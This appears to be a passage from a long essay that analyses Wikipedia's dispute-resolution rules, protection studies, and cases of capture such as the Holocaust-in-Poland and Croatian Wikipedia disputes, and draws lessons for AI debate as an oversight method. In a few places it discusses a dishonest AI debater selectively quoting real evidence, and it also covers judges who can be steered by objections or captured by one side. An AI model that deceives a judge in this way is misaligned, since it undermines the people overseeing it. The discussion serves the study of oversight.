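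Editors disagreed about the ban as well. In the comments below the report by Bri and colleagues, one argued that a reprimand and a short block would have been enough. This editor thought people had punished Sanger for what they feared he might do, since the one proposal he had pursued, to repeal "ignore all rules", had failed. Another said that Sanger had made credible threats to editors' safety, which justified more than a warning. During the discussion of the ban, a volunteer had written that if anyone else had behaved like this, "we'd have shown them the door long ago". Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, written by a Wikipedia editor, argues that the site needs contributors of every viewpoint but not "bad-faith publicity stunts".

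The rule against canvassing makes sense because the participants in a Wikipedia discussion also decide its outcome, so anyone who can summon thousands of supporters could win without a better argument. The equivalent in an AI debate would be a debater choosing the judge. But people who had opposed Sanger's proposals could also take part in the decision to remove him. He may have broken the rule, and Wikipedia may also have lost an advocate of an unpopular view. We can't tell from one case whether editors would have treated a popular advocate the same way.

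### What agreement is worth when people leave

Suppose 60 editors hold one view and 40 hold another. Losing is discouraging, so 20 per cent of the smaller group leave each year, compared with 5 per cent of the larger. Nobody joins or changes their mind. After five years, about 46 editors remain in the larger group and 13 in the smaller, so the majority has grown from 60 to 78 per cent. After ten years it is 89 per cent.

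The calculation doesn't depend on which side is right, so a mistaken majority would grow just as fast. Steinsson suggests that the same process may have occurred elsewhere, as when Trump's critics in the Republican Party retired instead of resisting, or when dissatisfied citizens emigrated from the European Union's more authoritarian states. The Signpost observes that almost no one would welcome the result in every case.

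An article can still become more accurate when editors leave, if they leave because they have run out of evidence. An editor who wants the article on homeopathy to say that it works will struggle to find a strong medical study that supports this, and may give up. Agreement among the remaining editors would then reflect the evidence, but if people leave because they are outnumbered or tired, it reflects who was in the majority at the start. These reasons for leaving are hard to separate on Wikipedia, because the editors who remained also voted on which sources counted as reliable.

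Better evidence would come from editors who opposed a text, stayed, and later defended it. Even then, some may have learned only which arguments succeed. For example, some of the pro-fringe editors who adapted began to cite the new rules on sources when a newspaper criticised a left-wing politician, and they may have done so without changing their politics.

In an AI debate neither side can leave, and experimenters can ask the judge for a probability before and after the arguments, so they can observe persuasion directly. But something like attrition could happen during training, because arguments that lose become rarer whether or not the judge was right to reject them. If a judge wrongly distrusts statistical evidence, both debaters will learn to avoid it, and a reader of their later debates would see no sign that a good argument had disappeared.

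## What happens when the rules of a dispute change

In Steinsson's account, new rules on sources helped one side win its disputes about fringe subjects. But editors also came and went while those rules took shape, so his history cannot show how much the rules alone helped. A quasi-experiment would give better evidence. Instead of applying a rule at random, it would use existing records to compare similar articles that the rule treated differently, ideally for reasons unrelated to how the articles would turn out.

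Wikipedia's most basic rules are hard to study in this way because they are old. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (Heaberlin and DeDeo, 2016) examined 1,976 pages about the English Wikipedia's norms. The twenty most central pages include those on neutrality, verifiability and edit warring. Editors wrote most of the twenty before 2004, when the site had less than 3 per cent of its peak number of active editors. These rules cover every article, so there are no articles without them for comparison. The best evidence is about narrower rules that apply to only some pages, people or sources.

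| What the rule restricts | Example | Whom or what it mainly stops | Counterpart in AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | Page protection, compulsory accounts | Vandals and newcomers | None, since developers choose the debaters |
| How often | Three-revert rule | Persistent opponents | Limit on turns |
| What counts as evidence | Rulings on sources | Arguments that rely on distrusted sources | Rules on what debaters may quote |
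| Who decides | Powers of administrators and closers | Editors who would rule on their own dispute | Choice of judge |

A vandal who replaces an article with insults isn't arguing for anything, and AI debate has no equivalent. So we can learn little about how to run a debate from a rule that improves Wikipedia by keeping vandals out.

### Locking an article

Suppose people without accounts keep adding insults to the article on the United Nations. Ruth can ask Wikipedia's administrators to protect the page. They would probably choose semi-protection, which stops people from editing if they have no account, or if their account is less than four days old or has made fewer than ten edits. Full protection allows only administrators to edit.

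Protection affects few articles but many readers. *Page Protection* (Hill and Shaw, 2015) found that in one week of December 2013, protected pages made up 0.37 per cent of the pages people viewed but received about 14 per cent of the views. Protected pages are unusual, so comparing them with the rest of Wikipedia would be misleading. *Popularity, Quality, and Protection in Wikipedia's Most-Read Articles* (Murimi, 2026) found that popularity is a significant sign that an article will need protection.

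A better comparison is with articles for which an administrator refused a request for protection. Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Protection from Evil and Good*, collected 127,098 protection requests from the English Wikipedia. Administrators granted 66 per cent of them and refused 20 per cent. In another 6 per cent, they left the page unprotected but took action against particular editors, such as blocking them.

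The researchers tried to approximate an experiment in which administrators decided each request at random. They used each article's length, quality score, past edits and recent reverts to estimate how likely an administrator was to protect it. Then they paired each protected article with a refused one that had been about as likely to get protection, covered the same broad subjects and had a quality score within a quarter of a grade. This gave them 24,154 pairs, which they followed from four weeks before the request to 13 weeks after it. They included only an article's first semi-protection, if it lasted no more than 91 days.

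To measure the effect, they used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose a protected article's score rises from 2.80 to 2.84, while its refused partner's rises from 2.80 to 2.82:

effect = (2.84 − 2.80) − (2.82 − 2.80) = 0.02

The method assumes that both articles would have changed by the same amount if the administrator had refused both requests.

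Ruprechter and colleagues reported their results in standard deviations of the quality score:

| Articles | Length of protection | First week | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 days | −0.017 | +0.016 |
| All | More than 7 days | −0.018 | +0.020 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | Less than 7 days | Similar to week 12 | −0.045 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 7 days | −0.043 | Back to normal |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 7 days | No clear change | +0.058 |

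The average effect is tiny. Half of the articles scored between 1.71 and 2.94, so a standard deviation is probably close to one full grade, and a gain of 0.02 standard deviations is about a fiftieth of a grade. Even the largest effect in the table is about a twentieth of a grade.

Protection seems to have helped good articles but held back poor ones. High-scoring articles kept their level if administrators protected them and declined if they didn't, while low-scoring articles improved more if they stayed open. Articles chosen for unusually high or low scores tend to drift back towards the average anyway, but this affects both articles in a pair, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Ruprechter and colleagues suggest that short articles have more to gain from newcomers, and more to lose when someone cleaning up vandalism removes a good sentence by mistake.

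The gain for high-scoring articles is less certain than the paper's summary implies. The 2023 preprint gives "p > 0.05" beside the gain of 0.058, which would mean it is not statistically significant. This could be a misprint for "p < 0.05", because the same symbol appears beside a gain of 0.061 for good articles on history and society, yet the researchers name only science and technology as a subject without significant effects. In the version published in 2025, Ruprechter and colleagues still conclude that protection benefits high-quality articles.

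The harm to poor articles lasted longest after the shortest protections, which is puzzling because a three-day lock cannot keep anyone out in week 12. Perhaps a neglected article gets most of its new contributors during a brief burst of attention, and even a short lock can shut them out. Or the two groups may have differed in some way that the matching did not capture.

### What a refused request can control for

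The refused requests matter because surges in editing often subside without protection. Edits surge before a request and fall immediately afterwards, whether or not the administrator grants it. A study of protected articles alone would have attributed that fall to protection.

A request for protection also draws attention to a page, and experienced editors may come to undo the damage even if the administrator refuses. Ruprechter and colleagues therefore call the articles that were refused protection a "quasi control". The study measures what protection adds to the help that a request brings on its own.

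Administrators, however, can read the page before deciding whether to protect it, while the matching relies mostly on counts. Two articles might each have had ten edits and six reverts in a day. In the first, six strangers posted insults, so the administrator protects it. In the second, Ruth and Omar kept undoing each other's work, so the administrator refuses and sends them to the talk page. Because vandalism and disagreement are different problems, the quality of the two articles might have changed differently even if both had been protected or neither had.

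Popularity could also distort the result. The researchers matched articles on recent edits but not on page views. A widely read article may be more likely to need protection and may also improve faster afterwards.

They also left out requests if administrators protected the article, or someone filed another request for it, within 90 days. If this removed refused articles whose problems returned, the remaining ones would do better than refused articles usually do, and the study would understate the benefit of protection. Only 39 per cent of first protections followed a request that the researchers could find. Administrators seem to have imposed most of the others on their own initiative, perhaps in more obvious cases.

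The study's biggest limitation as evidence about AI debate is that it covers semi-protection. Ruth and Omar both have old accounts and hundreds of edits, so they could continue their argument about the 160 wars on a semi-protected page. The study compares articles that were open to newcomers with articles that were not, so it doesn't test how preventing opponents from arguing affects an article. Its quality score also does not check facts.

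### Protection and later conflict

Protection might still calm a dispute without changing an article's quality score. DeDeo (2015), in *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia*, looked for this effect in the histories of 62 of the most-edited articles. He fitted a statistical model to each article's sequence of reverts and other edits, and found that articles alternated between two states, with reverts about 2.5 times as common in one as in the other. An article stayed in the same state for an average of 190 days.

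Articles seldom switched between the calmer state and the other one when administrators' restrictions on editing changed, which suggests that this protection did not usually end conflicts. DeDeo found 1,545 changes in protection, counting both new restrictions and the end of old ones. Only 136 of them, or 9 per cent, came within ten edits of a switch, although he would have expected just 35 by chance. When the two did coincide, the switch was usually in the expected direction. Articles moved to the calmer state in 80 per cent of the cases with new restrictions, and to the other state in 72 per cent of the cases where restrictions were relaxed.

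DeDeo had no refused requests for protection to compare against, so even this weak effect may overstate how much protection helps. Administrators tend to protect articles when trouble is at its worst, and some of these articles would have calmed down anyway.

The state with more reverts also wasn't necessarily the one with more arguing. Its typical pattern was a single edit followed by a single revert, often because somebody had removed vandalism. Long runs of reverts, which usually come from edit wars, were more typical of the state with fewer reverts overall. A move to that state could therefore mean that vandalism had stopped and the regular editors had resumed their argument.

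Disruptive individuals did not seem to cause the switches to the high-revert state either. DeDeo identified editors whom administrators had blocked unusually often for the number of edits they made. One of these editors was the most active person in the period around a switch in 212 of the 710 cases, compared with the 208 expected by chance. This is a reason to doubt that removing a few people would have prevented most of the switches, although a ban by the Arbitration Committee can decide who wins a particular dispute.

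Protection can also change how many people take part. Leah (2023), a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, described a comparison of protected articles with unprotected ones similar in activity, visibility and topic. The number of editors rose sharply after some protections and fell sharply after others. A small average effect, like the one Ruprechter and colleagues found, could therefore hide large changes in both directions.

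### Requiring an account

Wikipedia lets people edit without an account, and by one estimate these people commit as much as 97 per cent of its vandalism. Some editors have concluded that accounts should be compulsory, but most edits by people without accounts could still be good. Suppose they make 1,000 edits a week, of which 200 are vandalism, and requiring accounts stops 160 of the bad edits and 320 of the good ones. Vandalism from this group would fall by 80 per cent, but the site would lose two good edits for every bad one it avoided.

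In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis (websites that their users write together) that suddenly stopped letting people edit without an account. Wikia, a company now called Fandom, hosted the wikis. Hill and Shaw compared editing just before the change with editing just after it. Slightly more people created accounts and low-quality editing fell sharply, but most of the edits that the wikis lost were good ones.

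People who already had accounts also contributed less after the change. Hill and Shaw think that edits by outsiders, even poor ones, had prompted regular members to work on the same pages. For example, an outsider's clumsy paragraph about a peacekeeping mission may prompt Ruth to rewrite it and find a better source.

There were 136 separate changes, so a coincidence at one site is unlikely to explain the result. But sites may have introduced the rule when spam was unusually bad, in which case some of the fall in bad edits would have happened anyway. The sites also differ from Wikipedia, and a good edit to one of them may have nothing to do with a dispute.

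AI debate doesn't need a rule to keep vandals out. But the loss of good edits suggests a possible drawback of limiting a debate to two systems, since nobody else can mention something both have missed. This is only an analogy, because Hill and Shaw did not study arguments.

### Limiting reverts

The three-revert rule is much closer to the rules of a debate. It limits editors to three reverts in 24 hours, but reverting obvious vandalism doesn't count, so the rule mostly restricts people who disagree about what an article should say.

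The effect of Wikipedia's three-revert rule, which bars an editor from making more than three reverts on a page within 24 hours, is hard to isolate because the rule applies to every article. A researcher could compare editors who made a fourth revert 23 hours after their first with those who made it after 25 hours. Only the first group would have broken the rule, though administrators can block people in either group for edit warring. But editors know about the rule and can wait until the 24 hours have passed. Those who wait are probably more experienced or more determined than those who don't, so differences in what happened next might be due to the editors rather than the rule.

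DeDeo's results show that edit wars continued on heavily edited articles despite the limit. He suggests that answering a revert with a revert may help editors keep conflict under control, much as the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation elsewhere. The runs of reverts he found don't prove that editors ignored the rule, because two editors can make six reverts in a row between them without either exceeding three.

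The rule slows an argument down regardless of who is right. It also limits each person rather than each side, which gives the larger group an advantage, as it did in the disputes Steinsson studied. In an AI debate, the limits apply to each side, and some experiments also restrict how many words an AI critic may use.

### Ruling out a source

Rules about sources affect arguments most directly. If Ruth cites a newspaper that editors have agreed not to use, Omar can remove the citation without showing that this particular report is wrong.

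The English Wikipedia keeps a list of sources whose reliability editors have repeatedly discussed. In September 2021 it covered 356 websites, of which 54 were in the two lowest categories. Editors had "deprecated" 36 of these, meaning they had agreed that people should generally not use them, and had blacklisted the other 18 for persistent abuse such as spam. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) measured how long references to these sites stayed in articles. In the year before a ruling, the median reference lasted about 146 days before someone removed it, compared with about 45 days in the year after.

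This comparison of before and after doesn't include similar sources that editors never ruled on. Editors rule on a source because people have started objecting to it, so they might have removed references faster even without a ruling. But other figures in the paper provide a rough check. The share of Wikipedia articles that cited at least one of the 54 sites fell from 0.95 per cent before the list began in 2018 to 0.17 per cent in 2022. Over the same period, the share citing any of 791 dubious news sites on a list compiled outside Wikipedia stayed at 0.65 per cent. If editors had become stricter about sources in general, that share should have fallen too.

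Other language editions could provide a better test. According to *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023), only 12 editions had such a list in May 2023, and editors were keeping only six up to date. A researcher could track references to the same website in an edition that had ruled against it and in one that had not.

Baigutanova and colleagues left two tabloids, the Daily Mail and The Sun, out of their main analysis because editors had discussed their status several times. The result therefore provides the weakest evidence about the most disputed rulings. Blacklisting is also partly a response to spam rather than a result of argument.

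Editors don't apply a ruling to every article. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of Wikipedia with Elon Musk's Grokipedia, notes that the English list had grown to 880 websites but that editors don't enforce it strictly. About 22 per cent of Wikipedia articles still cited at least one source that editors consider generally unreliable. Johnson and colleagues explain that editors decide whether a source is suitable in context, often separately for each use, and that the list only summarises the outcomes of past discussions.

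Newcomers also have to learn what counts as a good source. Baigutanova and colleagues compared newcomers who had edited the same article on the same day as an experienced editor with similar newcomers who had not. On a random sample of articles, later edits by the first group raised the share of sentences missing a needed citation by an average of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for the second. The researchers matched the edits by size, topic and the article's existing references, but newcomers who choose busy articles may differ in other ways.

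None of these measures shows whether the articles became more accurate. The researchers did not check whether a source supported the sentence that cited it, and an unreliable newspaper is sometimes right. A correct ruling on a source saves editors from having the same argument on hundreds of talk pages, but a wrong one takes good evidence away from one side on all of those pages. A developer who restricted what AI debaters could quote would face the same risk, because the debaters could not use the excluded evidence to show that the restriction was a mistake.

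### Who decides, and what they look at

Ordinary editors make most of the decisions about whether a new edit should stand. They can't read every edit closely, so they use clues about who made it. Editors who lack an account or a user page (the profile that most regular editors create) look suspicious to them. As a result, they may be less patient with a good edit from a stranger than with a bad one from someone they recognize.

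Software might make this fairer by directing attention to the edit itself. ORES, the service that predicts article grades, also estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. A Wikipedia tool marks an edit with a coloured flag if that probability exceeds a threshold. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied these flags on 23 language editions. If the threshold is 0.40, an edit that scores 0.41 gets a flag and one that scores 0.39 does not, although the two are probably about equally good. A sudden jump in reverts at the threshold must then come from the flag. Researchers call this method a regression discontinuity design.

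The jumps were large:

| Flag | Editor | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Flags narrowed the gap between how often editors reverted people without accounts and people with accounts. At the "likely damaging" threshold, for example, it shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6. The gap narrowed because editors reverted both groups more often than before, but reverts of people with accounts rose faster.

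The software made treatment more equal for that group of newcomers but less equal for people who had accounts but no user page. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, a flag raised the latter group's chance of a revert from 5.6 to 18.1 per cent, compared with a rise from 4.0 to 7.4 per cent for people with a user page.

The flags mainly help editors find vandalism, but the result also matters for anyone who judges arguments with help. Editors may have reverted flagged edits because the flag made them look more closely, or because they trusted it without checking. An objection in an AI debate also directs the judge to a particular claim. This is useful if the judge then examines the claim, but a judge who rejects whatever the opponent objects to could be led to reject correct claims.

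TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a small sign that the extra reverts were not careless. When someone without an account was reverted, a third editor undid the revert 3.08 per cent of the time just below the "likely damaging" threshold and 2.81 per cent just above it. There was no clear change for people with accounts but no user page. This measure misses bad reverts that nobody noticed or bothered to undo.

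Flags only influence editors' decisions, whereas administrators and closers can settle a matter themselves. Ruprechter and colleagues note that studies have found judges' ideology affects their rulings, and they think the same could be true of administrators. Researchers could test this if requests for protection go to whichever administrator is available, because similar articles would then get strict or lenient administrators more or less by chance. Differences in what happened afterwards would show how much the choice of administrator mattered. The same test would not work for closers, because they choose their cases. Measuring the judge's effect would be much easier in AI debate, because developers can show the same debate to many judges and count how often the verdict changes.

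## Cases in which one side took control

Wikipedia relies on people to apply its rules, and a determined group can outnumber, outlast or block those people. Capture occurs when a like-minded group controls an article, a topic or a whole language edition and can exclude its opponents. The clearest example is the Croatian Wikipedia. Historians have also accused a group of editors of capturing the English Wikipedia's coverage of the Holocaust in Poland, and the records of that dispute show how a misleading claim can survive even after opponents have exposed it.

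### The Holocaust in Poland

In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) accuse the people behind eleven accounts of exaggerating how much Poles helped Jews, playing down Polish antisemitism and blaming Jews for their own persecution. The two historians examined 25 articles and nearly 300 talk pages, noticeboards and other records, and interviewed editors. The accused editors' main opponents included the accounts Icewhiz, François Robere and K.e.coffman.

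Some of the errors seem to have lasted because nobody challenged them. In 2015 an editor added a photograph of a Yiddish sign in Soviet-occupied Białystok, captioned as a Jewish banner welcoming the Soviet forces. The sign in fact advertised Soviet-imposed elections. Anyone who read Yiddish could have seen this, but the caption stayed until Icewhiz corrected it in 2018. Another article claimed for fifteen years that the Germans had run gas chambers at a concentration camp in Warsaw and killed 200,000 people there. K.e.coffman and Icewhiz removed that claim in 2019.

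Opponents did challenge other errors but still struggled to remove them. One error was about Jewish survivors who tried to recover their homes after the war. In May 2019, an editor called Tatzref added a sentence about them to the article on the history of the Jews in Poland. Tatzref wrote that the historian Łukasz Krzyżanowski had concluded from court records that "a relatively large number of properties" were returned.

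Krzyżanowski had actually written that survivors regained "the possession, and not ownership" of these properties. A court that restores possession lets someone have a house back without settling who legally owns it. He added that survivors immediately sold most of the recovered properties back to Poles, since they were poor and most of them were fleeing the country. Grabowski and Klein list what happened to Tatzref's sentence:

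| Date in 2019 | Edits |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Tatzref adds the sentence, and François Robere removes it |
| 15 May | My very best wishes restores it, and Robere removes it |
| 16 May | Piotrus restores it, Icewhiz explains the misquotation on the talk page, and Robere substitutes a more accurate summary |
| 17 May | Volunteer Marek restores Tatzref's version, and Robere removes it |
| 19 May | Volunteer Marek restores it |
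| 20 May | An administrator, El_C, protects the page and deletes Krzyżanowski's name, but leaves the claim |
| 3 June | Robere corrects the claim, and Volunteer Marek reverts him within the hour |
| 4 June | K.e.coffman corrects it again, and the other side gives up |

Tatzref's quotation was genuine, but it left out words that changed its meaning. The dishonest program in the experiment with handwritten digits could likewise choose which real pixels to show and which to leave out. A rule that debaters may show only real excerpts would not have stopped Tatzref. An opponent had to supply the missing words. Icewhiz did so within two days, but the claim kept coming back for almost three more weeks.

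Wikipedia's usual safeguards did little to help. The source was a scholarly book, so it met the site's standard for reliability, and nobody in the exchange broke the three-revert rule. Robere made five of the six removals and corrections, while three editors took turns restoring the sentence.

Icewhiz had asked El_C to step in. El_C removed the historian's name, because Wikipedia has strict rules about misrepresenting living people, but wrote about the rest, "Sorry, I don't see the problem". A dispute over what a source contains is easy to settle only if the judge can read the source. Krzyżanowski's essay is in Polish, so an administrator who could not read it would have had to trust one side's account.

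Grabowski and Klein slightly overstate the error. They write that El_C left in a claim that most property went back to Jews, but the sentence they quote refers only to "a relatively large number".

### Getting round the rules

A ruling against a source can also fail to keep its claims out of Wikipedia. "Mark Paul" is the pseudonym of one or more authors whose long online documents, according to Grabowski and Klein, are full of antisemitic stereotypes. In July 2018, after a request for comment that drew in uninvolved editors, the editor who closed the discussion ruled that Wikipedia should not cite this work. Seven months later, Tatzref added a paragraph claiming that Jews had reclaimed property easily after the war. The paragraph did not cite Mark Paul, but Grabowski and Klein show that it closely paraphrased one of the Mark Paul essays.

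One editor removed the paragraph, and Piotrus restored it, writing that he saw no "red flags". Another editor, Yaniv, then deleted it as "antisemitic vandalism". Volunteer Marek put it back and complained that Yaniv's description was a personal attack on the editors who supported the text. An administrator agreed and blocked Yaniv indefinitely. By enforcing a rule about conduct, the administrator removed one of the paragraph's opponents but left the paragraph in place. Icewhiz eventually replaced it with material from better sources, after the administrator had frozen the article for a month.

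Both sides could use the policy on living people. Volunteer Marek cited it when he deleted criticism of nationalist historians from their biographies, and François Robere cited it to remove the misquotation of Krzyżanowski.

The number of editors on each side mattered too. In August 2021 Robere proposed adding three sentences on a new Polish law that made it harder for Holocaust survivors to reclaim property. Eleven of the eighteen editors who responded to a request for comment opposed the addition. Grabowski and Klein name seven of the eleven, all of them accused editors or their allies. Without those seven, the vote might have been seven to four in favour. But people can honestly disagree about due weight, including whether a 2021 law belongs in an article about the Holocaust.

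It is harder to tell whether the accused editors coordinated their votes. Some of them had coordinated in the past. Emails leaked in 2009 showed that a group including Piotrus and Volunteer Marek had planned reverts and supported one another in disputes. Piotrus lost his powers as an administrator, and both were temporarily banned from articles on Eastern Europe. For later years, Grabowski and Klein rely partly on how quickly the same people appeared at the same articles, but editors with shared interests who watch the same pages would also appear quickly without any plan.

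The group also gave way at times. In 2021 one of the accused editors cited Ewa Kurek, whom Grabowski and Klein describe as a Holocaust revisionist, in the article on Jedwabne, a town where Poles murdered their Jewish neighbours in 1941. An outsider complained on a noticeboard for administrators. Volunteer Marek deleted the passage about four hours after it had appeared, and Piotrus and GizzyCatBella agreed with him, although all three had defended Kurek in 2018. Grabowski and Klein think the three realised they would lose, but they may also have thought the passage was wrong. Either way, outside attention seems to have made them give way within hours, which Robere alone could not do in weeks.

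### The accused editors' replies

Several of the accused published replies. In a 2023 notice about the article, the Polish website prchiz.pl listed three replies: one by Piotr Konieczny, who edits as Piotrus and researches Wikipedia at a South Korean university, one by Volunteer Marek, and one by Richard Tylman, who edited as Poeticbent. In a 2025 article in the journal *Holocaust Studies*, Konieczny called the accusations a conspiracy theory and traced them to an internet troll, meaning Icewhiz.

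Icewhiz's record partly supports this reply. The Arbitration Committee banned Icewhiz in 2019 for harassing opponents, and Grabowski and Klein themselves note that Icewhiz later edited under another name. But Icewhiz's conduct does not change what Krzyżanowski wrote, which anyone who reads Polish can check.

Grabowski also had a personal stake. He co-edited the book that contains Krzyżanowski's essay, and Wikipedia's editors had argued over the article about one of his own books. He and Klein chose which exchanges to present, so readers see few of the occasions when the accused editors were right. Their title also alleges intent, which is harder to prove than the errors. An edit history shows that Tatzref left out three important words, but not why.

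### A ruling on conduct

The Arbitration Committee opened a case in response to Grabowski and Klein's article and announced its decision on 20 May 2023. *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* (Bri, 2023) reports that the committee, as usual, ruled only on conduct, not on the history or the facts in the article.

The committee barred three editors from the topic. According to The Jerusalem Post (2023), they were Volunteer Marek, another editor who faced similar accusations, and an opponent who had tried to correct the distortions but had been uncivil. All three could appeal after a year. Most of the arbitrators voted against banning Volunteer Marek from Wikipedia. During the case, the committee also blocked GizzyCatBella as a second account of Jacurek, an editor whom administrators had blocked in 2011, so two of the eleven accused accounts belonged to one person.

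Klein told The Jerusalem Post that the message was "There's no problem with falsifying the past; just be nice about it." In Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia's Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*, she argues that the arbitrators had no expertise in the subject and should have asked historians for help. But the committee's restraint has a purpose, because if an elected panel could rule on history, a group that won enough seats could write its own version into every article. Advice from independent historians would reduce that danger, although someone would still have to choose them.

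The decision did include a stricter rule on sources. It covers any source on the topic other than a peer-reviewed article, an academic book from a reputable publisher or an article from a reputable institution. Once someone removes such a source, nobody may restore it without first getting consensus. This takes away the advantage of editors who can keep restoring a weak source for longer than others can remove it.

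The rule would not have stopped Tatzref's sentence about Krzyżanowski, which cited a scholarly book. The rule could also hurt the editors it was meant to help. Newspapers do not meet the standard, and Polish newspapers were the main evidence for some of the criticism that Volunteer Marek deleted from historians' biographies. Where the rule applies, an editor can remove that evidence once, and the other side must then win a consensus to restore it.

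### The Croatian Wikipedia

Outsiders could still overrule the accused editors on the English Wikipedia. On the Croatian edition, a small group of administrators was in control from at least 2011 to 2020. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and reverted or blocked editors who objected, as Kharazian, Starbird and Hill describe in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2024).

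Much of the distortion concerned the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as an ally of Nazi Germany. At Jasenovac, their largest concentration camp, the Ustaše murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma. The Croatian Wikipedia called Jasenovac a collection camp and a labour camp, and played down the crimes and the number of victims.

Croatian newspapers reported on the failure in 2013, and the education minister advised students not to use the Croatian Wikipedia, but its administrators stayed in control for another seven years. Each language edition chooses its own administrators and makes most of its own rules, so the English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had no authority there. Editors who criticised the Croatian administrators risked being blocked by them.

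The wider Wikipedia movement helped. In late 2020, after a discussion open to editors from every language edition, the most prominent of the administrators was banned from all editions. Others in the group lost their powers, and local editors began to repair the articles.

Kharazian, Starbird and Hill wanted to know why this had happened to the Croatian edition and not the Serbian one. The two are of similar size and age, their languages are closely related, and both attracted nationalists. The researchers interviewed members of both communities and people with roles across Wikipedia, and concluded that three conditions together had given the Croatian group its opportunity:

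- People saw the edition as a valuable thing to control.
- In its early years, the edition was slow to share administrative powers with newcomers.
- Its editors relied on personal ties and informal arrangements more than on formal rules and institutions.

Comparing the two editions gives stronger evidence about causes than a history of the Croatian edition alone, because the Serbian edition faced similar pressure and was not captured. But the researchers already knew which edition had failed when they looked for differences, and so did the people they interviewed. The three conditions also occurred together, so the comparison cannot show whether two of them would have been enough.

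The second condition matters most for AI debate, because it determines who can replace a bad judge. The Croatian administrators were both debaters and judges, and had a say in who else became an administrator. A developer can easily keep an AI debater from choosing the judge, but it is harder to give people outside the company a way to challenge a judge the developer has chosen badly.

### Israel and Palestine

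Editors have fought over articles on Israel and Palestine for most of Wikipedia's history. Supporters of each side accuse the other of edit warring, misusing sources and recruiting allies. In January 2025 the Arbitration Committee decided its fifth major case on the subject. As in the Polish case, it banned editors on both sides from the topic.

The committee also created a new penalty, the balanced editing restriction. In any 30-day period, no more than a third of a restricted editor's edits to articles and talk pages may be within the topic. If Ruth wanted to make 30 edits about Israel and Palestine, she would have to make at least 60 about other topics. The restriction makes it harder to win by persistence, but it does not distinguish a campaigner from a specialist who writes about only one subject.

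One dispute was about due weight. In July 2024, after a long discussion, editors renamed an article about allegations of genocide in Gaza "Gaza genocide". By late 2025 its opening sentence stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, wrote on the talk page that the article fell short of the site's standards. He wanted it to begin by explaining that some governments, legal bodies and other organisations had made the accusation and others had rejected it. Administrators had already protected the article because of edit warring.

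Many editors disagreed with Wales, whose opinion has no special authority over an article. They argued that neutrality means following the best sources, and that a government's denial should not count as much as scholars' work. They could cite a United Nations commission of inquiry, which had found in September that Israel had committed genocide. Israel rejected the finding, and the International Court of Justice had not yet ruled on South Africa's case against it.

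Both arguments rest on the neutrality rule. Critics of the article think a like-minded majority has taken it over, while its defenders think the majority is following the evidence. The vote on the title cannot settle this, because either kind of majority would have produced the same result. Specialists could survey the scholarship without relying on the sources the editors chose, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give a legal scholar's opinion relative to a historian's or a government's.

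This makes the dispute a poor example of proven capture. In the Polish case, Krzyżanowski's own words were enough to show that Tatzref's sentence was misleading, but no single page could show whether "Gaza genocide" is misleading.

### An encyclopedia without opposing editors

Elon Musk, who has accused Wikipedia of spreading propaganda, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. His company's AI system, Grok, writes the entries, so opposing editors do not argue over the text in public. Grokipedia started with about 885,000 entries. Researchers collected some of its entries and found that 56 per cent carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia.

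*What did Elon change?*, the comparison of the two sites published that November, included 2,056 entries on topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial. Only 7 per cent of these carried the notice, so Grok seems to have rewritten controversial entries much more freely than others. Of the 2,056 entries, 85.5 per cent cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 21.7 per cent cited one that Wikipedia has blacklisted.

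Wikipedia's own editors drew up that list of sources. Someone who thinks those editors favour one side would expect a rival encyclopedia to break their rules, and would not hold that against it. One of the two researchers also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the Wikimedia organisation, although they carried out the study independently.

The length of the entries affects the figure as well. Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, and a longer list is more likely to include a bad one. If a share p of all citations are to unreliable sources, and an article has n citations chosen independently, the chance that it includes at least one is:

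1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On Wikipedia as a whole, 2.9 per cent of citations are to unreliable sources. At that rate, an article with 35 citations would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one unreliable source, and an article with 70 would have an 87 per cent chance. Doubling the number of citations could therefore produce a figure like Grokipedia's without any fall in standards. Grokipedia's standards do seem to be lower, though, because 5.4 per cent of its citations are to unreliable sources.

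The researchers also used news-site ratings that did not come from Wikipedia. On Grokipedia, 6.4 per cent of the controversial articles cited a site in the lowest group, compared with 1.9 per cent on Wikipedia. This supports the conclusion that Grokipedia uses more poor sources, though the gap is much less dramatic than the 85.5 per cent figure suggests. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources Grokipedia and Wikipedia cite.

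Some entries contain problems that an opponent might have caught. The entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites a conversation in which someone asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok described the material in its answer as "some solid, some speculative", and a claim from that answer appeared near the start of the entry. An editor who disliked the claim would probably have objected that the encyclopedia was in effect citing itself. The researchers found 1,050 links to shared conversations with Grok.

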